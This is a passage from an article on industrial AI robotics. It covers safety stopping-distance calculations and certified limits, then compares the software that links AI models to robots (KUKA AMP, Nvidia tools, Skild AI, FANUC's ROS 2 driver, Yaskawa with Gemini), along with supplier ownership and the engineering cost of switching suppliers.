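Zones need spare room because an arm cannot stop instantly. If the safety function takes 50 ms to react, an arm moving at 500 mm/s travels 25 mm before it starts to brake, and another 25 mm while braking at 5 m/s². The boundary has to be at least 50 mm from anything the arm must not hit, plus a margin for measurement errors.

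People move too, so they need more distance. A basic calculation is:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's, t_r is the reaction time of the safety system, t_s is the time the arm takes to stop and d_s is the distance it travels while stopping. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s towards a robot moving at 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.15 m, S is 0.89 m. The full calculation adds allowances for sensor errors and for how far a person can reach past the sensor.

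Each extra 100 ms of reaction time adds 0.26 m, so a robot like FANUC's, which uses AI to avoid people, should also have a certified scanner or similar device. FANUC does not say whether the avoidance counts as a safety function. Even if it does not, the avoidance could be useful because a robot that moves aside early will trigger fewer safety stops.

The table shows what each certified limit does and what can still go wrong.

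| Limit | What the safety function does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stops the arm if it moves too fast | The arm slowly pushes a part into the wrong place |
| Force | Stops the arm if it presses too hard | A part breaks at a force below the limit |
| Zone | Stops the arm if it crosses a boundary | The gripper hits a fixture inside the permitted zone |
| Distance from people | Slows or stops the arm as someone approaches | The gripper drops a part when nobody is nearby |

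Engineers set these limits to protect people, but parts are often more fragile. If the force limit is 100 N and a connector bends at 30 N, the robot can ruin every connector it handles without triggering a stop. The engineer should add a lower limit for that step, perhaps 20 N, in the ordinary software and check each connector afterwards with a camera or an electrical test. These checks do not need safety certification, so the engineer can adjust them for each product.

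Safety stops also reduce production time. If a policy triggers one stop every 200 cycles and each cycle takes 10 seconds, the robot stops about once every 33 minutes of running. If a worker takes five minutes to clear each stop, the line loses about 13% of its time. The factory should therefore log each safety stop in its trials like any other intervention.

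## Choosing whose software connects AI models to robots

A factory with a tested AI model and a computer to run it on still needs software that turns the model's output into commands for particular machines. In its March announcement, KUKA said one of the industry's biggest questions was who would "own the interface between AI models and the real world". The answer matters to buyers because engineers build scenes, policies and data around that software, and may have to redo much of the work if they change supplier.

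### One instruction in KUKA AMP

KUKA hopes to control the interface with its Automation Management Platform (AMP). AMP sits between the machines and AI agents, which are programs that plan a task and carry it out step by step. Its three parts are shared meanings, standard actions and common data. KUKA describes them only in general terms, so the details in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a warehouse supervisor tells an AI agent to "clear this pallet".

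1. **Shared meanings** tell the agent which pallet the supervisor means, what is on it and what "clear" requires. If the pallet holds 24 boxes for a packing station, the agent has to unload them. If it is blocking a walkway, the agent has to move the whole pallet.
2. **Standard actions** are the commands the agent can choose from, such as "go to", "pick" and "place". To unload the boxes, it requests 24 picks and 24 places.
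3. AMP translates each action for the machine that will do it. A mobile robot might receive a destination and plan its own route. An arm's controller might receive a position for the gripper and calculate the joint movements.
4. **Common data** means that every machine reports back in the same form. If box 17 slips, the agent receives "pick failed" whichever arm dropped it, and can try again or call a worker.

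A shared layer like this saves the most work in a factory with many different machines. To connect three AI models to four kinds of machine, engineers might have to build 3 × 4 = 12 direct connections, but with a shared layer they need only 3 + 4 = 7. A factory with one model and one kind of robot needs only one direct connection, which a shared layer would replace with two.

Standard actions such as "pick" suit an agent that plans in steps but are a poor fit for a vision-language-action model, which works out the arm's positions itself. A buyer with such a model should ask whether AMP can pass those positions straight to the controller. A standard "pick" may also leave out useful settings, such as the suction pressure for a thin cardboard box.

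### AMP at KUKA's Toledo plant

In March, KUKA mostly described what AMP "will" do. On 29 July, KUKA (2026) announced that AMP was "live" at its plant in Toledo, Ohio, which makes the bodies of Jeep Wranglers and Gladiators. The plant has 285 robots and more than 60,000 connected devices.

In the same announcement, Marc Fleischmann, KUKA's chief software and AI officer, called the software an "alpha version" that KUKA was testing. Both descriptions can be true, since software can run in a working factory while controlling very little of it. KUKA does not say which tasks AMP performs in Toledo or give figures from before and after its introduction. KUKA has good reason to go slowly, because the plant makes a body about every two minutes and an hour's stoppage would mean around 30 fewer bodies.

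AMP also focuses on mobile robots at first, according to The Robot Report's *KUKA deploys Automation Management Platform for North American automakers* (2026), so an early version is more likely to help move a pallet than to unload it. A buyer who wants AMP for robot arms should ask to see it working on one, preferably at a factory that KUKA doesn't own.

KUKA does not present AMP as a replacement for ordinary robot programs. Its chief executive, Christoph Schell, says in *Physical AI Changes Global Manufacturing* that rule-based automation "remains the backbone" and that AI will add flexibility. This approach makes sense for a car-body line, where most welds are in the same place on every body.

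Neither of KUKA's AMP announcements mentions Omniverse or Isaac. The best evidence that the KUKA group works with Nvidia on simulation comes from Visual Components, a Finnish simulation company that KUKA bought in 2017. In September 2026, Visual Components announced FactoryLens, a viewing window that uses the Omniverse libraries to show factory layouts realistically (AZoRobotics, *Visual Components Launches FactoryLens, Extending its Collaboration with NVIDIA*, 2026). Users can change materials, record video and export layouts in OpenUSD.

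For now, FactoryLens mainly offers better visuals. Visual Components lists synthetic data, policy training and virtual commissioning with cameras as future uses. KUKA's simulation program, KUKA.Sim, uses Visual Components' technology, so KUKA customers have reason to ask whether and when KUKA.Sim will get the same functions.

### The robot maker's software or Nvidia's

The main advantage of a robot maker's own software is that the maker knows its controllers. Its simulator can predict an arm's timing accurately, and one company is responsible if the prediction is wrong. This is usually the easiest choice for a factory with one brand of robot and few engineers. But the maker has little reason to support a rival's arm equally well. KUKA says AMP will coordinate different robots and equipment, but a factory with FANUC arms should see AMP working with them before relying on it.

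A company can also work directly in Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab, train a model such as GR00T and run it on a Jetson. Its engineers can then use the same tools for several brands of robot and get new features without waiting for each robot maker to add them. They still need the robot makers' virtual controllers for accurate timing, and someone has to keep the software versions compatible.

In July 2026 Nvidia added Cosmos 3 Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that can interpret camera images and generate robot actions on a computer beside the machine (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia says developers can adapt it to a particular robot and its sensors in about a day. That estimate presumably excludes the time to collect demonstrations and test the result. The model belongs to an open family, but Nvidia lists only its own computers for it.

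### One model for several makers' robots

Skild AI offers a general AI model that works on robots from different makers. In March it announced partnerships with ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes wheeled factory robots. A company with both ABB and Universal Robots arms could teach a task once and adapt it to each arm, instead of maintaining two separate models.

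Skild AI wants to solve what it calls a catch-22: robots need data to improve, but only capable robots can collect it on the job. It plans to start in factories, where conditions are fairly predictable, and use the data to prepare robots for hospitals, hotels and eventually homes. The robot makers give it access to many more machines than it could install itself.

Customers could benefit from what the model learns elsewhere, but their own recordings are a large part of their value to Skild. The contract therefore needs the same training-data terms as one with FieldAI, and should also say whether the factory can give its recordings to another supplier.

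The robot makers described future benefits. Marc Segura, president of ABB Robotics, said integrating Skild's model "will help" customers automate more quickly, according to AAP's *Skild AI Expands Generalized Robot Intelligence Across Industries*. Skild's best-known factory job is at Foxconn, but it covers one task and has no published yield, so it provides little evidence about moving skills between robot brands.

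A buyer can test that. The supplier trains the model to do a task on an ABB arm, then moves it to a Universal Robots arm with the same gripper and cameras. If the second arm needs 20 demonstrations to reach the success rate that took 200 on the first, the shared model has saved a lot of work. If it needs 180, the factory might as well use separate models. The supplier should also train a new model from scratch on the second arm for comparison, because that arm may be better suited to the task.

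### Building on FANUC's open interfaces

A company with its own programmers can write the connecting software itself. FANUC America says its robots support the programming language Python as standard, and that FANUC has released an official driver for ROS 2, a widely used open-source collection of robot software. Programs in ROS 2 exchange messages in agreed formats, and the driver translates those messages for a FANUC controller.

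The company's software might receive a box's position from a camera, choose a grip and send the arm a path through the driver. FANUC also lets outside software stream joint positions at high speed, which suits a policy that continuously corrects the arm's movement. The arm may slow down or stop if new positions arrive late.

Universal Robots and Yaskawa publish ROS 2 drivers too, so engineers can reuse much of their code on other arms, but not all of it, because gripper signals, error codes, update rates and restart procedures after a fault differ between makers. The company also has to maintain the software, which is a serious risk if only one employee understands it.

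FANUC is also using Nvidia's AI to turn spoken instructions into Python code. This could help an operator who knows the job but cannot program. If the operator says "put the next row ten further back", "ten" could mean millimetres or centimetres, and "back" could mean away from the operator or towards the robot's base. The software has to choose one of the four combinations, and it could write valid code for any of them.

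Checking that the code runs would not catch a wrong guess about what an instruction meant, just as it did not catch the wrong release height in Zhou and colleagues' box-stacking tests. A safer system would repeat the instruction back with its units and direction, show the movement in ROBOGUIDE and wait for approval. FANUC America's announcement gives no error rate for the voice feature.

The Python code has an advantage over a trained policy because an engineer can read, correct and keep it. If the factory later replaced Nvidia's language model, the programs that model had already written would still run on the FANUC robots. Moving them to another brand of robot would mean rewriting the FANUC-specific commands.

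### What each choice costs to leave

The table shows what a factory would probably have to rebuild if it changed its software but kept its robots.

| Software | Scenes | Policies | Edge hardware | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker's layer | Anything the export leaves out, such as joints or sensors | Links to the maker's actions; the factory's own models can stay | Nothing, unless the AI computer is part of the controller | Logs in the maker's own format |
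| Nvidia's tools | Physics settings and some materials; shapes carry over in OpenUSD | Versions tuned for Nvidia chips; open models can move after conversion and new tests | Jetson modules, if the new software does not support them | Little, if the factory stored images, labels and robot recordings itself |
| Skild AI's model | Little, if the factory owns the scenes | The whole model, including what it learned from the factory | Depends on which computers the next model supports | Whatever the contract does not let the factory keep |
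| The factory's own software | Nothing | Nothing, though changing the robots would mean new commands and tests | Nothing | Nothing |

The factory's own software looks best here because the table leaves out the cost of writing and maintaining it. A company that expects to run two similar cells for five years may never recover that cost, but one that plans 50 cells with three brands of robot has much more to gain.

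### How far the industry depends on Nvidia

Nvidia is involved in most of these choices. It has invested in Skild, according to Reuters, and lists Skild among the companies building on its platform. FANUC's voice feature uses Nvidia's AI, and KUKA introduced AMP at Nvidia's conference.

In July 2026, Nvidia said that Fujitsu, the Japanese computer company, was exploring a shared platform with FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries to control robots and other machines. The platform would use Cosmos models, Isaac, NuRec and the Newton physics engine to train robots and test them before installation. If the three competing robot makers adopted it, their customers could mix brands more easily but would have more difficulty avoiding Nvidia's software.

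"Exploring" is a long way from a product. The same caution applies to the Cosmos Coalition, a group that develops open models for Physical AI on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia named 22 Japanese companies and organisations, including FANUC and Yaskawa, that "intend to join". Members can contribute to the Cosmos models and build on them, but Nvidia mentions no obligation to use only its models.

Simulation companies are also adding Nvidia technology to their products. In November, Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory control systems, was adding it to its Emulate3D simulation software, according to Automation World's *Rockwell Automation Integrates NVIDIA Omniverse Into Emulate3D* (2026). Through Emulate3D or FactoryLens, a factory could end up using Omniverse even if its robot maker does not. The factory would not necessarily be locked in, because a simulation company can replace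 a rendering library without making customers rebuild their layouts, as long as other software can also read the stored layouts.

Yaskawa shows that a robot maker can work with Nvidia and a competitor at once. On the same day in July that Nvidia named it as a future coalition member, Yaskawa announced a robot system that uses a Google DeepMind model, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6. Yaskawa's *MOTOMAN NEXT AI Robot's Agentic Robot System Powered by Gemini Robotics* (2026) describes how the system divides the work. Given the instruction "sort these parts", Google's model chooses the steps and their order. The robot's own software finds the parts, plans paths around obstacles and uses force sensing to check the grip. If the robot drops a part, it is supposed to detect the drop and try again.

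This division makes it easier to change models. A replacement would have to give the robot similar instructions but would not have to learn how to move a Yaskawa arm. The system still depends on Nvidia, though, because MOTOMAN NEXT runs its AI software on a Jetson. Yaskawa gave no release date or success rate.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, which Google DeepMind published in November 2026, describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and a 4% failure rate would be too high for most unattended lines. But the result makes Google a credible alternative for material-handling tasks, and a factory that tied its software to one company's model in early 2026 would now find it harder to try another.

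An automation company can also build AI into its platform with a chipmaker other than Nvidia. Bosch Rexroth, a German automation supplier, says it is working with AMD to run industrial AI directly at the machine (*Bosch Rexroth*, 2026). Its AI agent is supposed to write control programs and configure a machine's axes, but it doesn't replace a robot policy running on an Nvidia Jetson computer.

### What open formats and licences protect

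OpenUSD began at the film studio Pixar, and an industry alliance that includes Nvidia now develops it. Any company can write software that reads it. The standard covers shapes, materials and basic physical properties such as mass and joints, but a scene made for Isaac Sim may also contain settings that work only in Nvidia's PhysX engine. Even Nvidia had no automatic way to convert a PhysX scene for its Newton engine, so engineers moving to another company's simulator will probably have to retune contact settings by hand.

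Open code offers another kind of protection. Isaac Lab and Newton have permissive licences that let companies modify the code and use it in products. If Nvidia stopped developing them, users could keep using the last version, although few factories could maintain a physics engine themselves. FANUC America calls Isaac Sim open source, but the software relies on Omniverse components with separate terms, so a company that wants to sell a product based on it should read both sets of terms.

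Engineers often convert a trained model with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up models on its chips, but the converted file does not run on another maker's chips. The factory should therefore keep the original weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and the code that prepares the camera images, so that it can convert the model again for different hardware. It must then repeat its tests, because changes in numerical precision can alter the robot's movements.

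### Who owns the suppliers

A supplier's owner can affect which products the supplier supports and where it can sell them. Teradyne, the American test-equipment maker, owns both Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, and Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes wheeled robots. This shared ownership should make it easier for Skild to support both kinds of robot in the same factory.

Midea, a Chinese appliance maker, took control of KUKA in 2017 and bought out the last small shareholders in 2022. *Physical AI Changes Global Manufacturing* reports that KUKA's Chinese revenue passed €1 billion in 2025. That is more than a quarter of KUKA's total sales of about €3.7 billion. Chinese ownership probably matters little for a standalone robot arm, but it may matter more for AMP, which collects production data from across a factory. A customer with defence contracts should therefore check its security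 rules before choosing AMP. KUKA says it is developing AMP in the United States, but the customer also needs to know where AMP stores the data and who can read it.

ABB Robotics has the least certain future. In October 2025 ABB announced it would sell the division to SoftBank Group, the Japanese investment company (ABB, 2025). On 4 November 2026 SoftBank learned that China had prohibited it from buying the division's Chinese business, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). Three days later, the companies still had not said how this would affect the $5.375 billion global sale. They could try to leave out the Chinese business, renegotiate or abandon the deal.

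If the sale goes through, SoftBank will own ABB Robotics and part of Skild. Vision Systems Design's *SoftBank Acquires ABB Robotics to Boost AI-Enabled Automation* also lists the robot company Agile Robots and the warehouse automation companies AutoStore and Berkshire Grey among SoftBank's investments. ABB customers might get Skild's model earlier and with better support, but SoftBank would have less reason to help them use a competing one. Universal Robots would rely on a model supplier that shares an investor with one of its main rivals.

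A company buying ABB robots now should ask for commitments on software updates, spare parts and RobotStudio licences that remain valid under a new owner. A buyer with factories in China should also ask who would support the robots there if the Chinese business separated from the rest.

### Testing the exit before signing

Before choosing a supplier, a buyer can estimate how many hours of engineering work it would take to switch to another. Suppose for each cell, engineers would need 60 hours to rebuild the scene, 21 hours to record and label 200 new demonstrations, and 2.5 hours to repeat 300 trials. The total would be 83.5 hours per cell, or 835 hours for ten cells.

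If the factory has usable OpenUSD scenes that take 15 hours each to correct, and can train the new model on its old recordings, it needs only 17.5 hours per cell, or 175 hours in total. These figures assume it keeps the same arms. With different arms, the recorded joint positions and forces would no longer match, so it would probably need some new demonstrations.

The best time to check these assumptions is during the pilot, while the supplier still wants the order. The factory should ask for the scene, the original recordings and, if the contract allows it, the model's weights. An engineer from outside the supplier can then open the scene in another simulator, load the recordings into another training program and note what is missing. If the export lacks camera positions or force readings, the supplier can still add them to the contract.
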